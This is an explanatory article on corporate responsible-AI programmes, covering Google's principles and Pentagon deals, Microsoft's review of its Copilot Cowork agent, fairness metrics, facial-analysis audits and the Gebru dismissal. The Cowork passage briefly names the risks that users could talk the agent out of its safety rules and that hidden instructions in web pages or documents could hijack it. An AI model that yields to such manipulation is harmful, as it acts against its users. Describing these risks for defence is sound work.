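# Corporate responsible AI: principles, ethics teams and their critics

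## What companies promised in their AI principles

Responsible AI (RAI) is the corporate and academic effort to make AI systems fair, transparent, safe and accountable through principles, staff and procedures. Most large American technology companies took it up between about 2016 and 2019. A company would publish AI principles, which stated the aims its AI work should serve and sometimes the uses it refused, and then hire people and set up reviews to apply them. University researchers supplied many of the methods and some of the staff. Their main conference, now called FAccT (for fairness, accountability and transparency), first met in February 2018. Its early authors included employees of Microsoft and Google.

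Several pressures came together around that time. Researchers and journalists had begun to document bias in working systems. *Machine Bias* (Angwin and colleagues, ProPublica, 2016) reported that a risk score used in Florida courts wrongly marked black defendants as future reoffenders almost twice as often as white defendants. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) showed that commercial face-analysis products misjudged the gender of darker-skinned women far more often than that of lighter-skinned men. Employees with scarce skills started to object to particular contracts. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation took effect in May 2018, and a month later the European Commission appointed an expert group to write ethics guidelines for AI. A company could point all of these groups to its published principles, which is also why critics soon suspected ethics-washing, the use of ethical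 language to gain trust or avoid regulation without changing conduct.

Amazon, Facebook, Google, its sister company DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft also founded a shared forum, the Partnership on AI, in September 2016. It was set up as a non-profit to work out good practice with academics and campaign groups. Apple joined a few months later. Access Now, a digital-rights organisation, resigned in October 2020. Its staff wrote in their resignation letter that civil society's role in the Partnership was shrinking, and that they had not seen the Partnership change member companies' attitudes. They also favoured an outright ban on facial recognition that enables mass surveillance, which was further than the Partnership had gone. The Partnership still brings together companies, universities, media organisations and non-profits, and it publishes guidance on subjects such as synthetic media and the release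 of large models, but it has no power to make members follow that guidance.

### Aims and refusals

Companies' AI principles contained two kinds of statement, aims and refusals. An aim, such as "be socially beneficial", gives staff something to weigh. It rules nothing out by itself, because the company does the weighing and can judge a product beneficial overall even if it does some harm. A refusal ("we will not design or deploy" AI for some purpose) rules out a use before anyone knows how much money it would make. An outsider who learns that the company has built the forbidden thing can show a breach without having to argue about costs and benefits. Microsoft's six principles of 2018 (fairness, reliability and safety, privacy and security, inclusiveness, transparency, accountability) are all aims. Google's principles, which its chief executive Sundar Pichai released in June 2018, included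 both kinds.

Google's *AI Principles* open with seven objectives for AI: it should be socially beneficial, avoid creating or reinforcing unfair bias, be built and tested for safety, be accountable to people, build in privacy, meet high scientific standards, and be made available for uses that accord with these principles. The last objective concerns customers, and Google listed the factors it would use to judge their uses of AI: how close the technology is to a harmful use, whether it is unique or generally available, how large its effect will be, and whether Google is supplying a general-purpose tool or building something custom.

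Then came four areas in which Google would not design or deploy AI:

- technologies that cause or are likely to cause overall harm;
- weapons, and other technologies whose "principal purpose or implementation" is to injure people or directly facilitate injury;
- technologies that gather or use information for surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms";
- technologies whose purpose conflicts with widely accepted principles of international law and human rights.

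The entry on overall harm is barely a refusal, because Google wrote that where there was a material risk of harm, it would proceed "only where we believe that the benefits substantially outweigh the risks". The objective about social benefit involves the same weighing, and Google is the judge in both cases. The other entries have no such exception, but their wording is open to dispute. A technology can injure people without having injury as its principal purpose, and states disagree about which surveillance norms are internationally accepted. In the copy that Google still published in 2024, the section also ended with a notice that "this list may evolve".

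### The weapons clause from 2018 to 2026

Google's refusal to build weapons came out of a dispute over Project Maven, a Pentagon programme for which it supplied AI that helped to identify objects in drone footage. According to TechSpot, more than 4,600 employees signed a petition against the contract and at least 13 resigned. Google announced that it would not renew the contract and published its principles within about a week. Pichai wrote then that the company would keep working with the military in areas such as cybersecurity, training, and search and rescue, so the clause never barred military work as such. It might not have barred Maven either, because software that labels objects in video does not have injury as its obvious purpose, even if officers then use the labels to choose targets.

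Still, the principles had some effect on what Google sold. In October 2018 it dropped out of the bidding for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, saying it could not be sure the work would align with them and that it lacked some of the necessary certifications. But by December 2022 it had accepted a share of a $9 billion Pentagon cloud contract, according to The Next Web's *Google signed the Pentagon’s classified AI deal*.

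On 4 February 2025 Google deleted the section on applications it would not pursue. It replaced the section with a commitment to "appropriate human oversight, due diligence, and feedback mechanisms", meant to keep its work in line with what users want, its duties to society, and generally recognised international law and human rights, according to the Jersey Evening Post's *Google drops pledge on not using AI for weapons* (2025). James Manyika, a senior vice president, and Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, justified the change in a blog post by saying that AI had "evolved rapidly" since 2018 and by pointing to a global competition for AI leadership. Hassabis told Axios that "our values and our intent has not changed" and that a project's benefits must still substantially outweigh its risks (*Google's Hassabis explains shift on military use of AI*, 2025).

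Hassabis was right that the test was old. The 2018 text included it in both the objective about social benefit and the exception to the overall-harm entry. But that text also included refusals, and after February 2025 only the weighing test remained.

The change mattered in practice fourteen months later, on 27 April 2026, when Google signed an agreement letting the Pentagon use its AI for classified work, according to Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026). A spokesperson confirmed that Google had amended an existing contract and would provide access through an API, which lets the customer's own software call the model. The agreement's wording is less certain. It was reported mainly by The Information, a technology news site, and The Next Web's *Google signs classified AI deal with the Pentagon* traces the central phrase, "any lawful government purpose",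 to a single anonymous source. Biddle (2026), in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, published contract papers The Intercept had obtained through a lawsuit, but in September the government had still not handed over Google's terms for classified networks.

In the reported version of Google's agreement with the Pentagon, the parties agree that the AI system is not meant for autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance "without appropriate human oversight and control", and that it "should not be used for" either. The agreement does not give Google "any right to control or veto" the government's lawful operational decisions. Google also agrees to help adjust its safety settings and filters at the government's request. Lawyers quoted by The Decoder, in *Google signs AI deal with the Pentagon*, and by other outlets considered the safeguards weak. Charlie Bullock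 of the Institute for Law and AI said that "should not be used for" only signals that such a use would be unwelcome, so the Pentagon would not breach the agreement by going ahead. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center said that "appropriate human oversight" does not necessarily require a person to intervene between the identification of a target and the order to fire. OpenAI says it kept full control over its safety systems in a similar deal in February.

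On the day Google signed the classified military contract, more than 600 employees, over 20 of them directors or vice presidents, sent Pichai a letter asking him to refuse it, according to AFP's *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract* (2026). They argued that Google cannot see what anyone does with its models on a classified network, so it can be sure of staying out of serious harm only by taking no classified work at all. The letter later reached about a thousand signatures, but this time management did not give way. It wrote in a memo to staff that Google "proudly" works with the US military, according to Nolan's *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (2026).

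Several people then left. In August, Axios noted in *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026) that multiple employees had publicly given the deal as their reason. Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, left after drafting 25 pages of alternative contract language and oversight rules. Turner says in *Why I Left Google DeepMind* (2026) that Hassabis referred the draft to senior policy staff, who never evaluated it. Sofia Liguori, a research engineer, resigned in October over this contract and Google's cloud work for Israel.

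Google says its principles still govern defence contracts. In January 2026 Tom Lue, a vice president at Google DeepMind, told staff that the company had a "robust process" for checking defence partnerships against the principles, and that the main question was "whether the benefits substantially exceed the risks", according to a Business Insider report relayed by Claw Times. Some evidence suggests the process can stop a project. The following month Google withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon contest to build voice control for swarms of autonomous drones, although it had advanced in the competition. Its official reason was a lack of resources, but The Next Web reports that records seen by Bloomberg show the decision followed an internal ethics review.

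Turner concedes the drone case but makes two objections. He first argues that a case-by-case judgement is not a principle, because a principle is meant to commit you before the benefits start to look attractive. His second objection, which seems harder to answer, is that weighing benefits against risks requires knowing the uses, and Google has agreed to terms under which it will not know them.

### Where the documents agree

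Google's principles were one set among many, and two research groups tried to survey the whole field. In *The global landscape of AI ethics guidelines*, Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) systematically searched the web and existing collections, found 84 documents from companies, governments and other bodies, and coded each by theme. In *Principled Artificial Intelligence*, Fjeld and colleagues (2020) used their judgement to select 36 prominent documents, read them closely and identified eight themes. The two studies' categories do not match exactly, but the most common ones can be compared.

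| Theme | Jobin and colleagues (of 84) | Fjeld and colleagues (of 36) |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 73 | 34 |
| Fairness, justice, non-discrimination | 68 | 36 |
| Avoiding harm; safety and security | 60 | 29 |
| Responsibility; accountability | 60 | 35 |
| Privacy | 47 | 35 |

Jobin and colleagues found no principle that appeared in all 84 documents. Solidarity appeared in 6 and sustainability in 14. The smaller study by Fjeld and colleagues probably found higher rates partly because of its method. It covered prominent documents, which tend to be thorough, and counted a theme as present if a document contained any one of several related principles.

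The documents agree less than the table suggests. Jobin and colleagues found that "transparency" could mean disclosing source code or data, or giving explanations that a layperson can follow. Its purpose was sometimes to reduce harm and sometimes to build public trust, and a company can build considerable trust while disclosing very little. "Fairness" covered the removal of statistical bias, but also the right to challenge a decision and a fair share in the benefits of AI. Principles can also conflict. A developer who wants a system to work equally well for everyone may need to collect more data about minorities, which can conflict with privacy. Few of the documents contain a rule for resolving such conflicts. Both research groups counted mentions of principles in documents and did not set out to measure whether anyone behaved differently.

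### Whether principles can change conduct

*Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (Mittelstadt, 2019) gives a reason to expect that AI principles would not guide developers. The AI documents converge on something close to the four classic principles of medical ethics: do good, avoid harm, respect autonomy and be just. Mittelstadt argues that these principles guide doctors to some extent because of the setting in which doctors work, and that AI development differs from medicine in four respects.

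Doctors and patients share a goal, the patient's health, and a doctor has a duty to put the patient's interests first. A developer works for a company that answers to its shareholders, and has no comparable duty to put the interests of the people the system affects ahead of the company's.

Medicine has had centuries to develop professional norms for what a good doctor does in a given situation. AI developers come from many disciplines and share no such norms, so they have no established way to interpret a principle like "be fair".

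Hospitals have ethics committees, professional boards and past cases to help them put principles into practice. When Mittelstadt's paper came out, AI developers had few tested ways to turn an abstract principle into a design requirement.

Doctors who break the rules can be held accountable through a malpractice suit or the loss of their licence to practise. Developers need no licence, and breaking their employer's principles carries no penalty unless the employer chooses to impose one.

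Mittelstadt concludes from these premises that agreement on principles should not reassure anyone very much, because the hard disagreements return when someone has to apply them. One can object that the comparison flatters medicine, whose institutions also fail, and that the differences are not permanent, since companies have since worked on methods and legislators have started on accountability. These developments are compatible with his thesis, which is about principles *alone*, and he himself proposed licensing the developers of high-risk systems. The difference in aims and duties looks the hardest to remove, since a better review procedure does not change whom the reviewers work for.

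There is a little experimental evidence on whether principles change decisions. In *Does ACM's code of ethics change ethical decision making in software development?*, McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) asked 63 software-engineering students and 105 professional developers to make decisions in 11 short scenarios. They told some participants to consider the code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery, the main professional body for computer scientists, and gave the others no code. They observed no effect on the answers. The cases were hypothetical, participants saw the code once and briefly, and no boss or colleague could enforce it, so the result is weak evidence about rules backed by a review process. It does count against the hope that publishing good principles will alone improve decisions.

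In *The uselessness of AI ethics*, Munn (2022) goes further, calling the principles meaningless because their terms are too contested to apply, isolated because the industry and education system around them mostly ignore ethics, and toothless because breaking them has no consequences. He would rather focus on justice and how power works around AI systems.

Defenders of published principles reply that a principle is meant to give staff and the public a sentence they can quote back at the company, so that the company has more to lose by behaving badly. A principle can do this, they argue, without improving anyone's judgement. Google's weapons clause is a good test of this argument because it is about as specific as corporate principles get.

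The reply holds up for the early years, and "useless" seems too strong. Google cited its principles when it left the 2018 cloud bidding. In March 2026, some Pentagon officials were still reluctant to rely on Google because it had backed out of Maven, according to a New York Times report that Turner quotes. The clause also made the reversal visible, because reporters could compare the old text with the new one within hours, which nobody could have done with "be socially beneficial".

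But the clause did not stop the reversal. Google removed the promise before signing the contract, so the April 2026 deal did not break it. Even the old wording might not have prevented the deal, since injury is not the principal purpose of a general-purpose model like Gemini. Employees also had less leverage than in 2018. A former employee who had resigned over Maven told Nolan that layoffs had weakened staff and that Google had closed many of the internal mailing lists where people used to organise. Those who left had signed lifetime non-disparagement agreements. *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* (Breese, 2026) reports that Google told its UK staff only in November 2026 that it would not enforce the non-disparagement clause against former employees who criticise it.

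Anthropic, a rival developer, had its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons in its contract with the Pentagon, which could not remove them without Anthropic's consent. When Anthropic refused to give them up, the government designated it a supply-chain risk, and the company went to court. These serious consequences suggest that a firmer promise would have harmed Google too. A contract also needs a second party's agreement to change, whereas a company can rewrite a page on its own website alone. Unionising staff at Google DeepMind in Britain have asked for a similar constraint. According to Morningstar's *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks*, they want the weapons and surveillance commitment back, along with an independent ethics body and a right to refuse work on moral grounds.

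## How product reviews, documentation and fairness tests work

In 2019, Mittelstadt complained that AI developers had few tested ways to turn a principle into a design requirement. This is somewhat less true now that large companies have review procedures, standard documents and software for measuring bias. Researchers have interviewed many of the people who use these tools, but there is much less evidence on whether the tools change the products.

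### One product through Microsoft's review

Microsoft's review of Copilot Cowork, an AI agent it released in 2026, is a useful example because the company has published an account of it. Cowork carries out tasks for users, such as sending emails and rearranging calendars. Misunderstanding a request can therefore do more harm than a chatbot's bad answer, because the agent can email the user's colleagues in the user's name.

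The Aether Committee, which the researcher Eric Horvitz and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, founded in 2016, is the oldest of the bodies that oversee such products. It brings together technical, legal and policy staff to make recommendations, according to *Aether Committee*, a page on Horvitz's website. In 2019 it helped set up the Office of Responsible AI, which administers the rules while Aether advises senior leaders. A separate Ethics and Society team worked with product designers until Microsoft dissolved it in 2023. Aether is less prominent now, though Microsoft's website still named it beside the Office in May 2026, according to ConductAtlas' *Microsoft Responsible AI Standard* (2026).

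Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* describes a Responsible AI Council of vice presidents from across the business, led by Smith and the chief technology officer, Kevin Scott. "Responsible AI champions" in the product groups advise their colleagues and, according to Microsoft's *Responsible AI*, review their impact assessments.

Microsoft's rules are in its Responsible AI Standard, which it first wrote in 2019, updated in 2022 and redesigned over the past year. Some requirements now apply to every model, platform or application, and others only in certain cases, such as agents or chatbots that hold long personal conversations. A new chapter covers AI that Microsoft buys from others and deploys.

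A product team starts with an impact assessment, written before release, that describes whom the system may affect and how the team will reduce the harm. In Microsoft's published template, the team explains how the system will solve its intended problem, then lists each group of stakeholders and the potential benefits and harms to them. Microsoft's guide to the template also covers fairness, the readiness of the technology, the role of humans and uses the company restricts.

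Some of the template's questions serve to identify a "sensitive use". A system qualifies if its foreseeable use or misuse could

- affect someone's legal status or life opportunities, for example by ranking patients for access to healthcare;
- cause significant physical or psychological injury;
- restrict human rights, as cameras in public spaces might restrict the right to assemble.

Under the 2022 Standard, Microsoft requires the team to report a sensitive use to the Office, meet any extra requirements from the review, and recheck its systems against the definitions every year. Microsoft's *Put responsible AI frameworks in action* follows a face recognition case through this stage. A champion gathers the facts with the Office and looks for guidance in similar past cases. If there is none, or the case needs more expertise, the champion takes it to a working group of the Aether Committee.

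Cowork qualified because it is an agent. The reviewers worried that users could talk it out of its safety rules, that its output could be harmful or inaccurate, and that hidden instructions in a web page or document could hijack it. The product team tested for these problems and added safeguards. Cowork has to ask before it sends or changes anything, unless the user already gave permission in the original instructions, and it refuses to assess an individual employee's performance. Microsoft released it to a limited group of customers in late March 2026 and to everyone else in June. The company writes that the tests showed "a higher degree of resistance", but it gives no figures and does not say higher than what. Outsiders also cannot tell which safeguards the team would have built without the review.

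From July 2025 to June 2026 the Office handled more than 450 sensitive-use cases, about a quarter of the roughly 1,900 it has processed since 2019. More than 30% of that year's cases involved agents or similar automation. Another procedure covered nearly 2,500 generative AI products and features. Employees answer a short set of factual questions, and software directs them to the relevant requirements. The results depend a good deal on how candidly a team describes its own product, although Microsoft has added quality checks.

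These figures count the cases reviewed and don't show how often a reviewer delayed or refused a release. Formally, the Office can hold a product back by setting conditions, but the clearest public examples of refusal are sales that top management turned down. In *Microsoft turned down facial-recognition sales on human rights concerns* (Reuters, 2019), Joseph Menn reported Smith's account of a California law enforcement agency that wanted to scan the face of everyone its officers stopped. Microsoft declined because it expected the system to misidentify women and minorities more often.

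Reviews have also changed products. Microsoft (2022) decided to examine every system that claims to infer emotions, and announced that it would retire the features of its face-analysis service that guessed emotion, gender and age. More recently, reviewers of an image generator, MAI-Image-1, found that it might depict children when nobody had asked for them. The team tightened the filter, accepting that this would block some harmless pictures.

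A product team can also bypass a review. Microsoft and OpenAI had a joint safety board that was supposed to approve major releases. Kevin Roose reported in *OpenAI Insiders Warn of a 'Reckless' Race for Dominance* (The New York Times, 2024) that Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India without the board's approval. Microsoft at first denied this, then confirmed it.

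IBM has a central AI Ethics Board with members from several departments. The board sets policy and reviews difficult cases referred by contacts in the business units. Salesforce, which mainly sells software to other businesses, created an Office of Ethical and Humane Use in 2018 and relies more on rules for its customers. In 2019, for instance, it barred retailers that sell certain semi-automatic rifles from using its e-commerce software.

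### What the documents record and the fairness libraries compute

*Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru and colleagues, 2018) proposed the datasheet, which records why a dataset's creators made it, what and whom it contains, how they collected and labelled the data, whether the people in it consented, what it should and should not be used for, and who maintains it. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell and colleagues, 2019) introduced the model card, which describes a trained model's intended uses, the data behind it, how its makers tested it and how well it performs for different groups. Someone considering a face classifier for a border crossing could learn from the datasheet that the training photographs were mostly of white celebrities, and from the model card that the error rate is higher for other people.

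Documentation only works if developers include the unflattering details. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers of large models on 100 indicators of what they disclose about how they build their models, what the models can do and what happens after release. The average score was 41, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, Anthropic 46, Google 41 and OpenAI 35, while xAI and Midjourney got 14 each. Meta fell from 60 to 31. The 2025 edition made some indicators more demanding, so the fall in the average overstates the change in behaviour. Developers were especially secretive about training data, computing power and the effects of their models in use. The index measures only disclosure, so a developer could score well by thoroughly documenting a harmful model.

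Fairness libraries are free software that calculates the figures in such documents. The best known are AI Fairness 360 (AIF360), which IBM released in 2018, and Fairlearn, which began at Microsoft. Both use a model's predictions, the true outcomes and each person's group label to compare the groups.

Suppose a bank's model approves 60 of 100 applicants from group A and 40 of 100 from group B. The *demographic parity difference* is the gap between the approval rates, here 0.20. The *disparate impact ratio* is the lower rate divided by the higher, here 0.67, which is below the four-fifths (0.8) threshold that American employment regulators treat as a warning sign. Suppose also that 50 applicants in group A and 30 in group B would repay a loan, and that the model approves 45 and 27 of them, or 90% in each group. The *equal opportunity difference*, which compares approval rates among those who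 would repay, is then zero. *Equalized odds* also compares approval rates among those who would not repay. The model fails this test because it approves 15 of those 50 applicants in group A (30%) and 13 of 70 in group B (19%).

The same model is therefore fair by one measure and unfair by others, even though all of them are calculated correctly. When groups differ in how often they repay, an imperfect model generally cannot satisfy all the common measures at once. The libraries can also reduce a chosen gap by reweighting the training data, retraining the model under a constraint or setting different cut-offs for each group, but someone still has to decide which gap matters.

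### Gender Shades and the audit that followed

Disaggregated evaluation means reporting error rates separately for each group instead of one overall average. Its best-known use is *Gender Shades*, the 2018 study by Buolamwini and Gebru. They suspected that existing collections of test photographs contained too few dark-skinned women to reveal a problem, so they assembled 1,270 photographs of members of parliament from African countries (Rwanda, Senegal and South Africa) and Nordic ones (Iceland, Finland and Sweden). They labelled each face by gender and by skin type on a six-point scale that dermatologists use. Then they tested commercial systems from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++, which guessed whether each face was male or female.

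Microsoft's system was wrong on 6.3% of the faces overall. It made no mistakes on lighter-skinned men but was wrong on 20.8% of darker-skinned women. Darker-skinned women made up about a fifth of the faces but accounted for roughly 70% of the errors. Testing by gender alone or by skin type alone would have shown a smaller gap.

In August 2018, Raji and Buolamwini used the same photographs to retest the three companies and to test two that the first audit had not named, Amazon and Kairos. They reported the results in *Actionable Auditing* (2019).

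| Company | Lighter-skinned men, 2017 test | Darker-skinned women, 2017 test | Darker-skinned women, 2018 test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 0.0% | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | 0.8% | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | 0.3% | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Amazon | not tested | not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | not tested | not tested | 22.5% |

All three named companies had released new versions and improved, while the other two, Amazon and Kairos, had error rates like those in the first audit. This is some of the best evidence in the field that outside pressure changed a product, because it comes from measurements of the products themselves before and after. But it was not an experiment, and nobody had tested Amazon or Kairos in 2017, so they may also have been improving from a worse start. The named companies also knew which kind of photograph had exposed their errors, and doing well on portraits of politicians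 does not guarantee doing well on blurred images from a street camera.

Amazon objected that the audit had tested facial analysis, which guesses attributes such as gender, while police use facial recognition, which matches a face to an identity. The two tasks are different, but other tests found errors in facial recognition too. In 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union ran photographs of members of Congress through Amazon's system, Rekognition, which wrongly matched 28 of them to police mugshots. In December 2019 the US standards agency, NIST, reported that many recognition algorithms produced false matches 10 to 100 times as often for Asian and African American faces as for white ones.

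The companies halted sales only in June 2020, within weeks of a Minneapolis police officer's murder of George Floyd and the protests that followed. IBM told Congress that it no longer offered general-purpose facial recognition. Amazon announced a one-year moratorium on police use of Rekognition, and Microsoft promised not to sell the technology to American police departments until a national law governed it. The timing suggests that the protests were the immediate cause. The audits had been public for more than a year, and probably did more to determine which product the companies gave up. Employees, shareholders and civil-rights groups had also been campaigning against these sales, and in 2019 San Francisco had banned its agencies from using the technology.

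The halts have lasted, with qualifications. Amazon extended its moratorium indefinitely in 2021. In January 2024 the Justice Department disclosed that the FBI was starting a project with Rekognition. The stated purpose was to find things such as weapons and nudity in images, and Amazon said its policy had not changed. Congress has not passed the law that Microsoft was waiting for. In 2024 Microsoft also barred American police from using its Azure OpenAI service for facial recognition. IBM's promise was narrower than it sounded. In 2023 it signed a contract worth about $70 million to build a biometrics platform with face matching for the British Home Office, arguing that this was not a general-purpose product. Police forces can also buy from specialist suppliers that made no such promise.

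### What the people doing the work report

The outside audits show that a product can change. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, by Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026), is the broadest source on what happens inside companies. It reviews 161 studies published between 2019 and August 2025. In early studies, researchers mostly found individuals improvising, often after a public embarrassment. Since about 2023, they have found dedicated jobs, regular fairness tests and wider use of model cards, datasheets and fairness libraries. Some employees' performance targets include documentation. But more than 120 of the papers also reported that companies give responsible AI work lower priority than other AI development, and that it is short of staff, time and money.

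Nearly all the positive findings in this review concern procedures. A company that runs a fairness test before every release still needs a comparison like Raji and Buolamwini's to show that the released product is fairer. The tools can also mislead. Some practitioners delete the column for sex and assume that this removes the bias. Other data may still indicate a person's sex, and without the column the team can no longer measure the gap between men and women. Other practitioners run every metric in a library without understanding them and choose the results that make the model look fair.

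The evidence has other weaknesses. Interviews were the main method in 106 of the studies, with an average of 27 participants, and only two studies ran controlled experiments. Most of the studies do not focus on generative AI, and only nine included participants from Asia. All nine reviewers had already published studies of the kind they were reviewing, and five of them work at Microsoft Research. Microsoft has an interest in the finding that practice is improving, so that finding perhaps deserves more caution than the one about low priority.

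*Minimum Viable Ethics* (Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer, 2024), an interview study of 26 people who worked on AI ethics at eight companies, helps explain why a test may not lead to a fix. These staff had a fair amount of control over finding and measuring problems, because measurement did not interfere with other teams' work. Product teams made the final decision on fixes, which can delay a launch or remove a feature. One scientist, at a company with well-defined guidelines and release procedures, was brought into a major launch three months before the deadline and told, "It doesn't matter what you find or what you think." In another case, an ethics team wanted a generative AI product to block certain sensitive requests. The product team considered answering them a selling point and continued to allow them, but accepted stricter limits elsewhere.

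Ethics staff got their way more often when they could point to a legal risk, present the problem as a product defect or take advantage of a public crisis. A product manager who worked on fairness told Ahlawat and colleagues that there was "virtually no way" to get the work done if it would seriously hurt the product and there was no legal risk. These tactics leave out harms to small groups of users, and harms that are legal and profitable. Some interviewees accepted this arrangement. They saw their job as providing information and thought product managers were the right people to weigh it against cost and usefulness.

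*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) reports similar obstacles, based on 25 interviews, four of them with people who worked in machine learning without a focus on ethics. Companies reward product launches, and ethics staff often join a project too late to change much. Companies also manage by metrics, which don't capture prevented harms. An intern at a company that depended on user engagement had to look for proof that leaving a harm alone would lose more money than reducing engagement, and never found any. Frequent reorganisations also break up the personal relationships that ethics staff rely on in place of formal authority; the same intern had three bosses in three months.

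Ali and colleagues argue that the risk therefore falls on individuals. One man left his company because he expected to have to tell a team to cancel its launch, with nothing to protect him if he did. The sample is biased, since the researchers contacted more than 150 people and many declined, some because of non-disclosure agreements. One of the four authors works at Google Research. Ethics staff may also underrate their influence, or not hear about decisions that went their way. However, a director who had never consulted his company's fairness team said that ethical problems rarely came up there, though academics had repeatedly criticised the company for racial bias in its algorithms.

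Ethical concerns can also get lost for reasons other than commercial pressure. In *Beyond the principle-practice gap*, Do-Ngoc and Carmel (2026) interviewed 14 people who build or oversee AI systems meant to combat human trafficking, a field where most people believe in the cause. Concerns still got lost, partly because police, businesses and groups that support survivors recognised different things as ethical problems. A feature of an escort advertisement that an investigator reads as a sign of trafficking may also appear in advertisements for consensual sex work, and whoever picks the indicators may regard the choice as purely technical.

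Most of these interviewees already cared about ethics, but most developers have no particular interest in it. Nahar, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model*, observed about 22 hours of meetings and working sessions at one organisation whose governance team had prepared templates, workflows and training. Data scientists largely ignored these materials. One skipped the fairness section of a form, and one team filled in its assessments afterwards to show clients that it had complied. In an experiment with 29 practitioners, the researchers then used a language model to write short, surprising stories about harm from the participant's own kind of system, such as a maintenance algorithm that neglects the one lift a disabled employee depends on. Participants who read these stories spent about ten times as long looking for possible harms as those who read blander ones,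 and found more kinds of harm. The experiment measured engagement with the exercise, but not whether participants later changed their models.

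## What happened when ethics staff and advisers disagreed with management

Most disputes between ethics staff and product managers stay inside the company. A few became public between 2018 and 2026, and they give some idea of how much power the objectors had. Some had written research papers, some advised product teams, and others sat on outside panels. Hardly any could stop a product, and nearly all depended for their job or panel seat on the company they were criticising.

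### Research papers

Timnit Gebru, who co-wrote *Gender Shades*, joined Google in 2018 and led its Ethical AI team with Margaret Mitchell, who was first author on the model cards paper. The team studied the kinds of models Google was building and could publish its findings, subject to internal review of every paper. It had no authority over products, so publication was its main means of influence.

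In 2020 Gebru, Mitchell and several colleagues wrote a paper about large language models with Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington. Google's search engine already relied on such a model. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) argues that researchers should stop treating ever larger models as the obvious way forward. Training them takes a lot of electricity and money. The benefits go mostly to people who are already well off, while climate change first harms people in places like the Maldives and Sudan.

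"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" also objects to the training data, because a huge sample of the web is still unrepresentative. OpenAI collected the text for GPT-2 by following links from Reddit, where 67% of American users in 2016 were men. Filtering can make the sample even less representative. The dataset behind one of Google's largest models excluded every page containing any of about 400 words, most of them related to sex, and so probably lost many pages written by and for LGBTQ people. Nobody can document a collection this large afterwards, so the paper recommends gathering only as much text as a team can afford to document.

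The rest of the paper is mainly about meaning. It calls a language model a "stochastic parrot" because the model strings words together by probability, "without any reference to meaning". Readers still assume that somebody meant the text, which makes errors and propaganda more convincing. The paper argues that researchers make a similar mistake when they treat high test scores as progress towards understanding.

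Gebru and Jeff Dean, then head of Google's AI research, disagree about how the internal review went. Platformer published both of their emails to colleagues in *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google*. Dean wrote that the authors shared the paper a day before the conference deadline, although Google required two weeks, and submitted it without waiting for comments. Gebru wrote that she told the public relations and policy staff about the paper before writing it, and sent it to more than 30 researchers for feedback.

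In November 2020, a week before Gebru's holiday, Megan Kacholia, a vice president at Google Research, called her to a meeting at a few hours' notice. Kacholia told her to retract the paper by the 27th, though Google would also have accepted removing its employees' names. When Gebru asked who had objected and why, she learned only that her manager could read her a confidential document. She wrote a detailed response to the criticisms she could find out about. By her account, management ignored it and repeated the order.

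Gebru then said she would take her name off the paper if Google told her who had reviewed it and what they had said, and agreed to a more open process for future papers. The Los Angeles Times' *Google AI ethicist says she was fired after challenging company on diversity* (2020) reports that she told Kacholia she would plan to resign after a transition period if there was no more discussion. She also wrote to an internal mailing list for women and their allies, urging them to stop writing documents about diversity because nobody at Google was accountable for the results. The next day, 2 December, Google rejected her conditions and ended her employment immediately.

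Dean told staff that Google accepted Gebru's "decision to resign". Gebru says Google fired her, and the evidence mostly supports her. She had offered to leave at a later date if Google refused her conditions, but Google made her departure immediate. Its message, quoted by the Columbia Journalism Review, justified this by calling parts of her mailing-list email "inconsistent with the expectations of a Google manager", which is a reason for dismissing someone.

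Dean said the paper ignored too much relevant research, particularly newer work on making large models more efficient and less biased. Bender replied that it drew on a wide literature and that she was open to adding references. MIT Technology Review's *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google* (2020) reported that the draft had 128 references. The draft mentioned work on smaller models and on measuring bias, but argued that these efforts were not enough. Nicolas Le Roux, a Google researcher in Montreal, wrote that the company had always checked his papers for sensitive material and never for the quality of the literature review.

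Dean had a point about energy. The paper's most striking figure, 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, is another group's estimate for an unusual procedure in which a computer tries out many model designs. In *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (2021), Patterson and colleagues, including Dean, calculated that Google had emitted about 3 tonnes when it actually ran the procedure. But reviewers normally ask authors to correct a figure like that. It does not explain an order to withdraw the paper, which the conference's own reviewers accepted.

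The claim about meaning, which Dean's email did not mention, has held up less well. Later models have solved new mathematical problems, and researchers found that a small model trained only on sequences of Othello moves had formed an internal representation of the board. The warning about undocumented data still applies, judging by the 2025 transparency index.

About 2,700 Google employees and 4,300 outside supporters eventually signed a letter protesting Gebru's treatment. The paper came out in March 2021 with only four names on it, and Mitchell is listed as "Shmargaret Shmitchell" of "The Aether".

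By then Mitchell had lost her job too. Tech Brew (2021) reported that she had used an automated script to search emails for evidence of discrimination against Gebru. Google locked her out of her account in January and fired her in February. It said she had broken its code of conduct and security rules by taking confidential business documents and other employees' private data. Many employers would dismiss someone for that, so her case is less clear than Gebru's. Still, an employee who suspects retaliation may have few permitted ways to collect evidence of it.

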